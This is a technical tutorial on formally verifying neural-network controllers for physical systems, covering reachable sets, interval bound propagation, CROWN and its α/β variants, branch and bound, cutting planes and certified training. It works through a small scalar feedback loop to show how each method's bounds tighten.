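# Verifying neural-network controllers with reachable sets, and training controllers to be verifiable

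## The control loop, the safety requirement and the reachable set

A neural-network controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. It takes in the system's current state, such as the position and speed of a drone, and outputs a command, such as a thrust. Engineers usually train such networks in simulation, which tends to produce good behaviour on average but does not guarantee how the system behaves in the worst case. Verification takes a mathematical model of the physical system, a trained network and a set of starting states, and tries to prove that no start in the set leads to a forbidden state. It combines the reachability analysis of control systems, which computer scientists and control engineers have worked on since the early 1990s, with methods that machine-learning researchers later developed for verifying neural networks in isolation, mostly with image classifiers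 in mind.

### The loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Write x(t) for its state at step t, a list of numbers, and u(t) for the control input, the command that acts on it. The controller is a function π, which the network computes, and the plant is a function f, which may come from physics or may itself be a model learned from data. At each step the controller computes u(t) = π(x(t)), the plant moves to f(x(t), u(t)), and the new state becomes the controller's next input. Plant and controller together form the closed loop:

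x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))).

The state of a real plant changes continuously. Xiang and Johnson (2018) treat that case in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*. Their controller reads the state at fixed instants and holds its command until the next reading. The step-by-step form above is simpler and is enough for the definitions.

Each neuron in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function to the result, z. The most common activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. The network is linear over any set of inputs that activate the same neurons, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear.

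The smallest loop that shows the later difficulties has one state and one input. The plant is x⁺ = x + u, where x⁺ is the state one step later. The controller has two ReLU neurons, one for x and one for −x:

u = −k·ReLU(x) + k·ReLU(−x).

For positive x the second neuron is zero and u = −kx. For negative x the first is zero and u = k·(−x), which is again −kx. The network is a roundabout but standard way to write a linear function. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) uses the same pair of neurons to replace a neuron that has no activation function. With k = 0.5 the loop halves the state at every step, so 0.8 goes to 0.4 and −0.6 goes to −0.3. From the start set [−1, 1], the true set of next states is [−0.5, 0.5]. The example is useful because this set can be worked out by hand, so any states a verification method reports outside it come from the method, not the system.

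### Three requirements, three checks on sets

The reachable set R(t) is the set of all states the closed loop can be in at step t, starting anywhere in a given set X₀. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) define it recursively in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, with R(0) = X₀ and R(t+1) the set of states the closed loop can reach in one step from R(t). They also allow noise in the motion and the measurements, within known limits, and the reachable set then includes every state that some permitted noise could produce. In the scalar example, R(t) is [−0.5ᵗ, 0.5ᵗ]. The horizon T is the number of steps the proof should cover.

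A safety requirement can be stated as a condition on these sets. A denotes the set of unsafe states, G denotes a goal region, and F(S) denotes the set of states that the closed loop reaches from S in one step.

| Requirement | Check | Scalar example, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | R(t) and A share no state, for every t from 0 to T | A is everything below −1.2 or above 1.2; no R(t) leaves [−1, 1], so the check passes |
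| Reach-avoid | The avoid check, and R(T) lies wholly inside G | G = [−0.3, 0.3] and T = 2; R(2) = [−0.25, 0.25], so the check passes |
| Stay inside S | F(S) lies wholly inside S | S = [−1, 1]; F(S) = [−0.5, 0.5], so the check passes |

The third check covers a single step, but if one step from S always ends in S, then every later step does too. Such an S is called an invariant set. If it also contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, it proves safety with no time limit. Finding such a set is difficult. A classical aid is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step.

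Limiting the analysis to a finite horizon often loses little. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* that engineers often know that any failure would show up early, and that a model with uncertain, drifting parameters may be useless far into the future.

### Why simulation does not prove safety

The usual way to test a controller is to pick starting states, run the loop from each and check for safety violations. A single violation is enough to show that the controller is unsafe, but completing a thousand runs without one does little to show that it is safe, because those runs cover only a thousand of the infinitely many starting states in [−1, 1].

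A ReLU network can fail on starting states that lie between the sampled ones. Three extra neurons are enough to add a narrow spike to the scalar controller's output. Suppose the spike drives the state past 1.2 from an interval of starts 0.001 wide and does not affect nearly all other starts. A thousand starts drawn uniformly at random from [−1, 1] all miss that interval with probability (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. More runs make a miss less likely, but they always leave gaps between samples, and ruling out a failure there requires information about what the network does in those gaps.

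Rarely reached states also occur in systems that weren't designed to have them. Chen and Sankaranarayanan ran 5,000 random simulations of a small system with three state variables, four modes of motion and no neural network, and only six runs entered one particular mode. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. Simulation remains the better tool for finding faults, and they note that guided searches for a bad run have had more success in industry than proofs have.

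### Bounds, and what a failed check means

Computing R(t) exactly is rarely practical. A ReLU network maps a flat-sided region to a union of several flat-sided regions, one for each linear piece of the network that the original region touches, and the number of regions can multiply at every step. Verifiers therefore compute a reachable-set bound, which is a simpler set, often a box, that is guaranteed to contain R(t) and is usually larger.

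The simplest tool for this is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and operates on the ranges so that the result contains every possible outcome. For example, if a lies in [1, 2] and b lies in [3, 5], then a + b lies in [4, 7].

A bound on the reachable set, meaning a larger set that contains it, is enough for a proof. Xiang and Johnson show that if the bound contains no unsafe state, neither does the true set. The same reasoning covers the other requirements, because if the bound lies inside the goal, or inside S, so does the true set.

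When a bound touches the unsafe set, either the system can reach that set or the bound is too loose, and the bound alone does not show which. Suppose a method returns [−1.3, 1.3] as its bound on the scalar example after one step, and everything beyond ±1.2 is unsafe. If k = 0.5, the true next set is [−0.5, 0.5], so the bound is correct but loose, and the controller is safe. If k = 2.3, the loop becomes x⁺ = −1.3x, the true next set is exactly [−1.3, 1.3], and the controller is unsafe.

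Chen and Sankaranarayanan give a medical example, again without a neural network. For one version of an automated insulin controller, the computed sets proved that a modelled patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. The analysis could not establish that limit for a second version, but this does not show that the second version is dangerous.

A bound's looseness is how much larger it is than the reachable set, and the control loop makes it worse. Everett (2021) explains in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that the network's output influences its own next input, so looseness at one step enlarges the set from which the next step starts. A method that gives tight enough bounds for a single pass through a network may give bounds too loose to be useful after twenty.

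### Soundness, completeness and cost

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Soundness is indispensable but easy to achieve, since a program that always gives up is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property in the class it handles. In practice, tools stop at a time limit. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) apply to control problems in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

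Complete verification is computationally hard even for a single pass through a network. Given a ReLU network, linear conditions on its input and linear conditions that describe a bad output, deciding whether some permitted input produces a bad output is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. Bollig explains that the complementary problem, proving that no such input exists, is coNP-complete.

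In the first published proof, Katz and colleagues used the bad input itself as the certificate. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that nobody had shown that the input's digits stay few enough to write down. They repaired the proof by using the list of active ReLUs as the certificate instead. With the list fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, finds a bad input or rules one out in polynomial time. Many of the later methods rely on this idea. Their analysis also shows that the whole problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, and that the problem is already hard for networks with one layer and a single output.

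The naive complete method is to try every list. Two neurons give four lists, one of which (both active) can never occur in the scalar controller. Two hundred neurons give about 10⁶⁰. A closed loop runs the network once per step, so over ten steps even the two-neuron controller has 2²⁰ lists, more than a million, counting those that can never occur.

No one knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, but whether one exists is still open, so calling a problem NP-complete does not mean that it needs exponential time. Many researchers made the stronger assumption that exponential time is unavoidable for 3-SAT, the logic problem from which Sälzer and Lange derive the hardness of the network problem. OpenAI proved that assumption false in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. The result makes no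 practical difference to verifying controllers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger formula.

Without a time limit, no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU controller, whether the closed loop ever reaches a given set. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*. In their construction, the plant's new state is simply the control input. The network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. At each step it carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a primitive computer that can add one to a counter, subtract one, and jump to another instruction when a counter is zero. Repeating the loop runs the program, and no algorithm can decide,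 for every such program, whether it halts. A complete verifier therefore needs a finite horizon or a restricted class of systems. An invariant set can still prove a particular loop safe for all time, but no procedure finds such a set in every case.

### From checking to training

How hard a controller is to verify depends on how the network computes its commands as well as on what the commands are. The scalar controller written as a single neuron, u = −0.5x, has no ReLU, so exact verification reduces to linear programming. The two-neuron version computes the same commands but uses ReLUs, which make exact verification hard. Training can therefore improve a controller's verifiability, meaning how tightly a given verifier can bound its behaviour and how much computation the verifier needs to do so.

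Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from doing what its designers want. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and training repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss in the scalar example is the square of the next state from x = 1, it equals (1 − k)². At k = 0.5 its gradient is −1, so a slightly larger k lowers the loss. This loss depends on only one starting point, whereas certified training uses a loss computed from guaranteed bounds over a whole set of starting points. This is feasible because the bound computation itself has gradients, as Li and colleagues note of alpha-beta-CROWN.

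Engineers usually start by specifying the plant model f, the start set, the unsafe and goal sets, and the horizon. They then bound the network's output over the current set of states, using intervals or CROWN, a method that encloses the output between linear functions of the input. They propagate the result through the plant model and repeat around the loop until the end of the horizon. If the check fails, they determine whether the controller really violates the requirement or the bound is too loose, because the two problems need different fixes. Then they retrain with the bounds included in the loss and check again. This last check is necessary because a low training loss is not a proof. Only a sound verifier's result on the final, fixed weights proves that the controller is safe under the model, and that proof applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate.

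## Bounding a network's output with intervals and with CROWN

The fastest way to bound a network's output is to push a box of possible values through it one layer at a time, which machine-learning researchers call interval bound propagation. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes each layer's box by its centre μ and its radius r, the half-width along each coordinate. A layer that multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds constants b moves the centre to Wμ + b and changes the radius to |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, the ends of the new interval are the function's values at the ends of the old one. The method takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

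### What intervals lose

For the scalar controller with k = 0.5 and starting states in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1]. The command −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x) therefore lies in [−0.5, 0.5], which is its exact range. The error arises when the plant adds the command to the state. Interval arithmetic adds [−0.5, 0.5] to [−1, 1] and returns [−1.5, 1.5], three times as wide as the true set [−0.5, 0.5].

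The state could reach 1.5 only if it started at x = 1 and the controller issued the command +0.5, but the controller issues +0.5 only at x = −1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it tracks the ranges of the state and the command separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x. The computed range therefore grows by half in one step, although the loop actually halves the state at every step. This range also overlaps the unsafe region beyond ±1.2, so the safety check fails even though the controller is safe.

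Gowal and colleagues remove one instance of this problem by merging the network's last linear layer with the requirement. Suppose two outputs both equal a hidden value h in [0, 1], and the requirement concerns their difference. Bounding each output separately gives [−1, 1] for the difference. Combining the weights first gives h − h = 0, which is exact. CROWN merges in the same way at every layer.

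### Enclosing a neuron between two lines

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, and other groups independently found similar algorithms. Interval propagation bounds the output F(x) between two numbers, while CROWN bounds it between two linear functions of the input x, for every x in the starting box. The coefficients of these functions show how the output changes with each input, information that intervals discard.

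The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the activation functions need replacing. Let a neuron's input z lie in [l, u]. (From here on u is the upper end of a range, and π(x) stands for the control input.) If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0 it is always inactive. Neither case needs an approximation. When l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable, meaning that it can be in either state, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

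αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins (l, 0) to (u, u). Because ReLU is convex, it never rises above this line between l and u. The lower line passes through the origin. It is at most z for positive z and at most 0 for negative z, so it never rises above ReLU. Such a pair of lines is called a linear relaxation.

Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always used a lower line parallel to the upper one. On image classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer, the adaptive method could certify input disturbances as harmless up to a size 19 to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin could, but it took roughly twice as long to run.

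A small area at one neuron does not guarantee a tight bound at the output. If the network is ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], the line with slope α = 1 gives a lower bound of −1, while intervals give 0, the exact minimum. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) note in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* that α = 0 gives provably tighter bounds than interval propagation. With other slopes, a user can compute both bounds and keep their overlap, which still contains the true set.

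### Substituting backward

Suppose the output is F = Σ cᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ = ReLU(yᵢ) are the outputs of the last hidden layer. To bound F from below, CROWN replaces each hᵢ by one of its two lines, and the sign of cᵢ decides which:

- if cᵢ is positive, the lower line, because a value that is too small makes the sum too small;
- if cᵢ is negative, the upper line, because a value that is too large makes the sum too small once the negative weight multiplies it.

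For an upper bound on F the two choices swap. Either way the result is linear in the neuron inputs y. For the lower bound, write it as F ≥ A·y + d. The inputs y come from the layer before through y = Wh′ + e, where h′ are that layer's outputs and e its constants. Substituting this adds no error:

F ≥ (AW)·h′ + A·e + d.

The row vector AW now replaces c. We repeat the same two steps, choosing lines by sign and substituting the weights, for each earlier layer until we reach the network's input, which gives the bound F(x) ≥ a·x + b.

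Turning this into a number requires no solver. If each xᵢ lies in [pᵢ, qᵢ], the minimum of a·x + b puts xᵢ at pᵢ where aᵢ is positive and at qᵢ where aᵢ is negative:

min = Σ max(aᵢ, 0)·pᵢ + Σ min(aᵢ, 0)·qᵢ + b.

Zhang and colleagues also allow quadratic curves in place of lines, but the curves require an iterative optimiser instead of this simple formula.

In the scalar example the function to bound is the next state,

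x⁺ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x).

Both neurons have inputs in [−1, 1], so for each the upper line is (z + 1)/2. The two areas that Zhang and colleagues compare are equal here. Take α = 0, which makes the lower line zero. For the upper bound, ReLU(x) has a negative coefficient and becomes 0. ReLU(−x) has a positive one and becomes (−x + 1)/2, which contributes −0.25x + 0.25. Hence

x⁺ ≤ 0.75x + 0.25,

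and the largest value on [−1, 1] is 1, at x = 1. The lower bound is 0.75x − 0.25, whose smallest value is −1.

The bound [−1, 1] is still twice as wide as the true set, and a better α tightens it, but it is already tight enough to verify this controller. It excludes the unsafe states beyond ±1.2, and because it lies inside the starting set [−1, 1], that set is invariant and the controller is safe for all time. Interval propagation does not prove that the controller avoids the unsafe states or that the starting set is invariant.

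### Ranges inside the network and the cost of finding them

Each neuron's relaxation depends on a range [l, u] for its input. This range must be guaranteed to contain every value the input can take, because the upper line falls below ReLU outside it and the proof would then be invalid. The first layer's ranges follow directly from the starting box. For a deeper neuron, CROWN treats the neuron's input as the network's output and runs the backward substitution from there, using the ranges already found for earlier layers.

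This recursion slows CROWN down. In a network with m layers of n neurons, bounding all of layer k takes time proportional to kn³, and bounding every layer takes time proportional to m²n³. CROWN is still much faster than solving the problem exactly. Zhang and colleagues processed networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, whereas the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours on a network of 300.

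Xu and colleagues compare the methods in units of r, the computation needed for one ordinary run of the network. Intervals take a small multiple of r. One backward pass takes r for each output if the inner ranges are already known. Finding all those ranges by further backward passes takes r for each of the N neurons involved. To reduce this, people usually compute the inner ranges with a faster method and use the backward pass only for the final output. Li and colleagues say backward propagation takes about as much computation as a gradient, which holds for a single output once the inner ranges are known.

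The faster method can be interval propagation or a forward mode, which carries linear functions of the input forward from layer to layer. Forward mode takes r computation for each input variable, so it needs a lot of computation for an image with thousands of pixels but little for a controller that reads a dozen state variables.

A small network from Xu and colleagues shows what the backward direction gains. It has two inputs, x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3], and computes

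h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂),
g₁ = ReLU(4h₁ − 2h₂), g₂ = ReLU(2h₁ + h₂),
F = −2g₁ + g₂.

With α = 0 throughout, and inner ranges from forward mode for the backward pass, the bounds come out as follows.

| Method | Bound on F | Width |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [−33, 18.9] | 51.9 |
| Intervals | [−56, 32] | 88 |
| Forward mode | [−56, 24.3] | 80.3 |
| Backward mode | [−42, 24.3] | 66.3 |

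The difference between −56 and −42 comes from h₁, which feeds both g₁ and g₂. In the backward pass, −2g₁ becomes −3.5h₁ + 1.75h₂ − 31.5, and g₂ equals 2h₁ + h₂ exactly because it never needs clipping. The sum contains −3.5h₁ + 2h₁ = −1.5h₁, so most of the dependence on h₁ cancels before a line replaces h₁. Forward mode bounds g₁ and g₂ separately, using the upper line for h₁ when bounding g₁ and zero when bounding g₂, so the h₁ terms don't cancel.

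How much the extra computation helps depends heavily on the network. Xu and colleagues measured how often a verifier could prove that replacing one word with a synonym leaves a text classifier's answer correct, using classifiers that had no special training. On a Transformer with 82 percent ordinary accuracy, the verifier proved this for 0.6 percent of the test sentences with intervals, 60.6 percent with forward mode, and 65 percent with forward and backward mode together. On an LSTM, a network that feeds its own output back in at every word much as a control loop does, it proved this for 0.6 percent with intervals and for none with either linear method.

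### Plant and controller as one graph

Backward substitution works on any function whose steps can each be bounded by lines. Xu and colleagues generalised it from layered networks to computation graphs, in which each node performs one basic operation and each arrow carries a result to the next operation. They call this family of methods LiRPA (linear relaxation based perturbation analysis) and implement it in auto_LiRPA, an open-source library for PyTorch. A user writes the function as ordinary code and the library derives the bounds, much as PyTorch derives gradients. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses auto_LiRPA to compute bounds and adds splitting.

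The algorithm keeps one set of coefficients per node, starting with 1 for the output node and 0 for every other node. It then repeatedly picks a node whose coefficient is complete, meaning that every later operation using the node has already added its contribution. It replaces the node with the appropriate line in terms of the node's inputs, adds the resulting coefficients to those inputs, and resets the node's coefficient to zero. When it finishes, only the graph's inputs have nonzero coefficients, and Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting linear functions enclose the output.

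The addition matters most for control. In the scalar loop, x enters the plant directly, with coefficient 1, and through the controller, whose upper bound has coefficient −0.25. The algorithm adds these coefficients to get 0.75, so the controller's correction offsets part of x in the bound.

This benefit disappears if the verifier bounds the controller alone and passes only an interval to the plant. CROWN's lines for the command are −0.25x − 0.25 and −0.25x + 0.25, which give the range [−0.5, 0.5], and adding that range to [−1, 1] gives [−1.5, 1.5] again. A better network verifier cannot help, because [−0.5, 0.5] is already the exact range of the commands. Everett points to the same weakness in earlier reachability methods that assumed the controller could output its extreme values at every state. Li and colleagues avoid it by treating f(x, π(x)) as one graph. One of their examples is a learned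 plant model of the form x + 0.1·N(x), where N is a network with two hidden layers. As in the scalar loop, x affects the output both directly and through a network.

### Products and sines

A graph that includes the plant contains operations that a plain ReLU network lacks, such as multiplying speed by the sine of a heading angle in a vehicle model. Each of these operations needs its own relaxation.

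For a product vw, let v lie in [l_v, u_v] and w in [l_w, u_w]. Neither v − l_v nor w − l_w is negative, so their product is not negative either. Multiplying out (v − l_v)(w − l_w) ≥ 0 gives the first line below, and the other three pairings of ends give the rest:

vw ≥ l_w·v + l_v·w − l_v·l_w
vw ≥ u_w·v + u_v·w − u_v·u_w
vw ≤ l_w·v + u_v·w − u_v·l_w
vw ≤ u_w·v + l_v·w − l_v·u_w

These four planes are the McCormick envelopes. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) derives them by looking for the planes that leave the least volume between the lower and upper bounds. The two lower planes do equally well by this measure, and so do the two upper ones. Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a valid lower bound, and *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) makes the weighting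 adjustable, much as α is for ReLU. The error of the first plane is exactly (v − l_v)(w − l_w), so halving both ranges cuts its largest error to a quarter.

Sine bends downward between 0 and π and upward between −π and 0. On a range where it bends downward, the chord between the end points lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. On a range where it bends upward, the chord lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. When a range contains both kinds of bend, the 2024 method first tests whether the chord is a valid bound and otherwise uses a tangent. On [−1.5, 1.5], for example, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it near z = 0.73, a point found by binary search, with a slope of about 0.75. For ranges that cover several peaks, the method shifts the end points by multiples of 2π and searches in the same way. Zhang and colleagues used similar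 chords and tangents for tanh and the sigmoid, two S-shaped activation functions, and measured about 20 percent more computing time than for ReLU.

Consider a car's sideways speed v·sin θ, with v between 1 and 2 metres per second and θ between 0 and 0.5 radians. The chord gives sin θ ≥ 0.959θ, and the tangent at zero gives sin θ ≤ θ. With sin θ in the role of w, the first McCormick plane reduces to v·w ≥ w and the third to v·w ≤ 2w. Substituting backward,

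0.959θ ≤ v·sin θ ≤ 2θ.

The lines give the range [0, 1], slightly looser than the [0, 0.96] from intervals. They help only when a later part of the graph also depends on θ, such as a steering correction, because the coefficients of θ can then cancel.

### Bounds on derivatives

Some requirements involve a function's derivatives. For a plant that moves continuously, a Lyapunov function V must decrease along the motion, and its rate of decrease depends on the derivatives of V. A function's Jacobian is the table of its derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. Li and colleagues bound the Jacobian by extending the function's computation graph. Starting at the output, they attach to each operation a new node that computes its local derivative, and they connect these nodes using the chain rule. The Jacobian is then the output of a larger graph, so backward substitution can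 bound it as it would any other output.

For a ReLU network the chain rule multiplies weight matrices by the slopes of the neurons, each of which is 0 or 1. An unstable neuron's slope δ could be either, and Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, allow it any value in [0, 1], which also covers the kink at zero. The new nonlinear operation is the product J·δ, where J is the derivative arriving from later layers. Suppose J lies in [L, U] with L < 0 < U. The product then lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0), and the upper limit is simply ReLU(J), so the familiar chord applies. The lower limit is the same shape turned upside down:

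|L|(J − U)/(U − L) ≤ J·δ ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

They prove that no other pair of lines in J is tighter. An older method, RecurJac, used flat lines at L and U. For J in [−1.5, 1.5], the sloped lines enclose half as much area as the flat ones.

They tested their method by bounding the local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a small difference between two inputs in a given region. On a small network with 32 neurons per hidden layer, the exact value was 12.13 and their bound without splitting was 12.28. On a larger network for recognising handwritten digits, where no exact value was available, their bounds averaged 688, compared with 1,091 for RecurJac and 3,257 for multiplying the norms of the layers. Most controllers are closer in size to the small network, so bounds for them may also be tight, but these tests did not involve closed loops.

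This relaxation is loose on the scalar loop, whose derivative is 1 − 0.5(δ₁ + δ₂), where δ₁ and δ₂ are the slopes of the two neurons. Exactly one neuron is active at any nonzero x, so the slopes sum to 1 and the true derivative is 0.5. The relaxation lets each slope vary independently in [0, 1], so it bounds the derivative only to [0, 1]. This bound proves that two trajectories never move apart, but not that they get closer.

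### Why the bounds have gradients

A CROWN bound is computed from the network's weights by addition, multiplication, division and choices between cases. For example, the slope u/(u − l) depends smoothly on l and u while the neuron stays unstable, and l and u are bounds computed from earlier weights. Automatic differentiation can therefore compute the gradient of the final bound with respect to each weight, which training on the bound requires. The formula changes where a coefficient changes sign, a neuron stops being unstable, or a rule switches α from 0 to 1. The gradient exists between these switches, though some of them can make the bound jump.

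A bound's gradient is not always useful for training. For the scalar controller with a general k between 0 and 1, the true largest next state from [−1, 1] is 1 − k, so a larger k helps. The interval bound is 1 + k, so minimizing it pushes k toward 0, which switches the controller off. CROWN with α = 0 gives the upper bound (1 − k/2)x + k/2, whose maximum is 1 for every k, so its gradient with respect to k is zero.

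## Tightening the bounds: better slopes, splitting and cutting planes

With the slope α fixed at 0, CROWN bounds the scalar loop's next state by [−1, 1], which is twice as wide as the true range, and the bound's gradient with respect to the controller's gain k is zero. A better slope fixes both problems in this example. Harder cases also need either splitting into smaller problems or adding constraints on the network that are lost when each neuron is relaxed separately.

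### Choosing slopes by gradient ascent

Keep α free in the scalar loop with k = 0.5. For the upper bound, ReLU(x) has a negative coefficient and becomes αx, while ReLU(−x) becomes (1 − x)/2 as before:

x⁺ ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. The lower bound is the mirror image, so the bound's half-width is 1 − 0.5α. It falls from 1 at α = 0 to 0.5 at α = 1, where the bound is the exact set [−0.5, 0.5].

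α-CROWN finds such slopes automatically. It computes the gradient of the final bound with respect to every slope, moves each slope a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and puts any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back at the nearer end. Every slope in that range gives a valid bound, so the search can stop after any number of steps without losing soundness.

The ranges of the inner neurons also depend on slopes. If each neuron has its own set of slopes, the number of slopes grows with the square of the layer width, so *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shares one set among all the neurons in a layer.

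The better slope also corrects the gradient used in training. With α = 1 and a general k, the upper bound is (1 − 1.5k)x + 0.5k. When k ≤ 2/3, its maximum is 1 − k, which is the true largest next state. The gradient of this maximum with respect to k is −1, so training moves toward a larger k.

Choosing better slopes does not always make the bounds tight. With k = 1 the controller cancels the state in one step, so x⁺ = 0 for every x. The upper bound is now (0.5 − α)x + 0.5, and even the best slope, α = 0.5, gives [−0.5, 0.5]. The bounds stay loose because each neuron has its own pair of lines, which do not include the constraint that the two neurons are never active together.

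### Splitting neurons

Branch and bound splits an undecided problem by picking an unstable neuron with input z and creating two subproblems, one for z ≥ 0 and one for z < 0. The neuron is linear in each, so it no longer needs a relaxation. The verifier bounds both subproblems, drops any it can prove, and splits another neuron in the rest. The property is proved once no subproblem remains.

Plain CROWN makes poor use of the split, because it still minimises over the whole starting box, including inputs that violate the condition on z. If k = 1 and both neurons are split, the next state in the case where both are active is x − x + (−x) = −x. The conditions x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0 leave only x = 0, so the true value is 0. CROWN minimises −x over all of [−1, 1] and returns −1, which is a looser bound than the −0.5 it gave before any split.

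β-CROWN enforces the conditions through multipliers, one nonnegative number β per split neuron. To bound F from below on the side z ≥ 0, it subtracts βz from F. On the side z < 0 it adds βz. Two facts make the result sound:

- Wherever the condition holds, the added term is zero or negative, so the new function is never above F.
- The method then minimises the new function over the whole box C and ignores the condition. Minimising over a larger set can only lower the minimum.

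The argument needs β to be nonnegative and nothing more, so a badly chosen multiplier costs tightness but never soundness. In the backward pass, the term simply changes the coefficient of z when the substitution reaches that neuron. Wang and colleagues write the final bound as

min F(x) over x in C that satisfy the splits ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of [ min over x in C of (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c ].

Here a and c are the coefficients that CROWN produces when β = 0, and P and q describe how the multipliers change them. All four are computed from the weights and the inner ranges. For a fixed β, the amount of computation grows with network size at the same rate as in CROWN, and gradient ascent can tune β together with α.

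In the subproblem with both neurons active, a multiplier β on the second neuron's condition, −x ≥ 0, changes the function to minimise to −x − β(−x) = (β − 1)x. Its minimum over [−1, 1] is −|β − 1|. This bound rises from −1 at β = 0 to the exact value 0 at β = 1, then falls, so it never exceeds the true value.

Multipliers also detect subproblems that contain no inputs. Suppose two splits require x ≥ 0.5 and −x ≥ 0.5. Subtracting β(x − 0.5) and β(−x − 0.5) from F leaves F + β, which grows without limit as β grows. Since F is finite at every input, its minimum cannot be infinite unless the subproblem is empty. CROWN with splitting but without multipliers does not detect such cases and is not complete. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with splitting is complete for ReLU networks.

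Earlier verifiers enforced the conditions with linear programming solvers, which are slow and hard to run in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). β-CROWN reaches the same bound as the linear program when the inner ranges are fixed and α and β are set to their best values. It can get a tighter bound than the linear program by also tightening the inner ranges.

The practical gain comes mostly from speed. On 100 properties of a small image classifier, with a one-hour limit for each, a verifier based on linear programming averaged 2,368 seconds and about 1,000 subproblems, and left 36 percent of the properties undecided. With the same rule for choosing which neurons to split, β-CROWN averaged 226 seconds and about 510,000 subproblems, and left 6 percent undecided. It took roughly 0.4 milliseconds per subproblem instead of 2.3 seconds. A rule that tests the few most promising neurons before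 picking one cut the average to 118 seconds and the undecided share to 3 percent.

A verifier can also stop early, because the lowest bound over all current subproblems is a sound bound for the original problem. For one handwritten-digit classifier, CROWN alone proved that small disturbances leave the answer correct for 15.8 percent of 1,000 images. β-CROWN with splitting raised this to 72.7 percent, averaging seven seconds per image. Attacks on the same network showed that no verifier could prove this for more than 73.2 percent.

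### Cutting planes and other nonlinear operations

A cutting plane is an extra linear condition that every real run of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. The scalar controller has two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). Bounding them with separate lines allows the point x = 0, h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0, which no input produces. The condition h₁ − h₂ = x holds for every input and excludes that point. It also reduces the next state x − k(h₁ − h₂) to (1 − k)x, so the bound is exact for every k without splitting.

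The multiplier argument covers such conditions too, since it works for any linear inequality that holds on all real runs. (An equation counts as two inequalities.) Useful conditions are hard to find because a large network satisfies countless linear conditions and most of them do not tighten the bound. GCP-CROWN brought general cutting planes into bound propagation, and a later method, BICCOS, derives them from the branch-and-bound search.

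Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero removes the need to relax it, but the sines and products in a plant model never become linear, however small the range. GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method of Shi, Jin and colleagues for general nonlinearities, also splits the input ranges of these operations, which gives tighter bounding lines on each part. For sin z on [0, π], the lower line is the chord between the endpoints, at height zero, and its largest error is 1. After a split at π/2, the largest error on either half is about 0.21. Further splits shrink the error, but it reaches zero only in the limit.

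### Splitting the input

The alternative is to split the starting set. Splitting the scalar loop's starting set at 0 makes both neurons stable on each half. With k = 0.5, CROWN then computes x⁺ = 0.5x exactly and returns [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5], whose union is the true reachable set.

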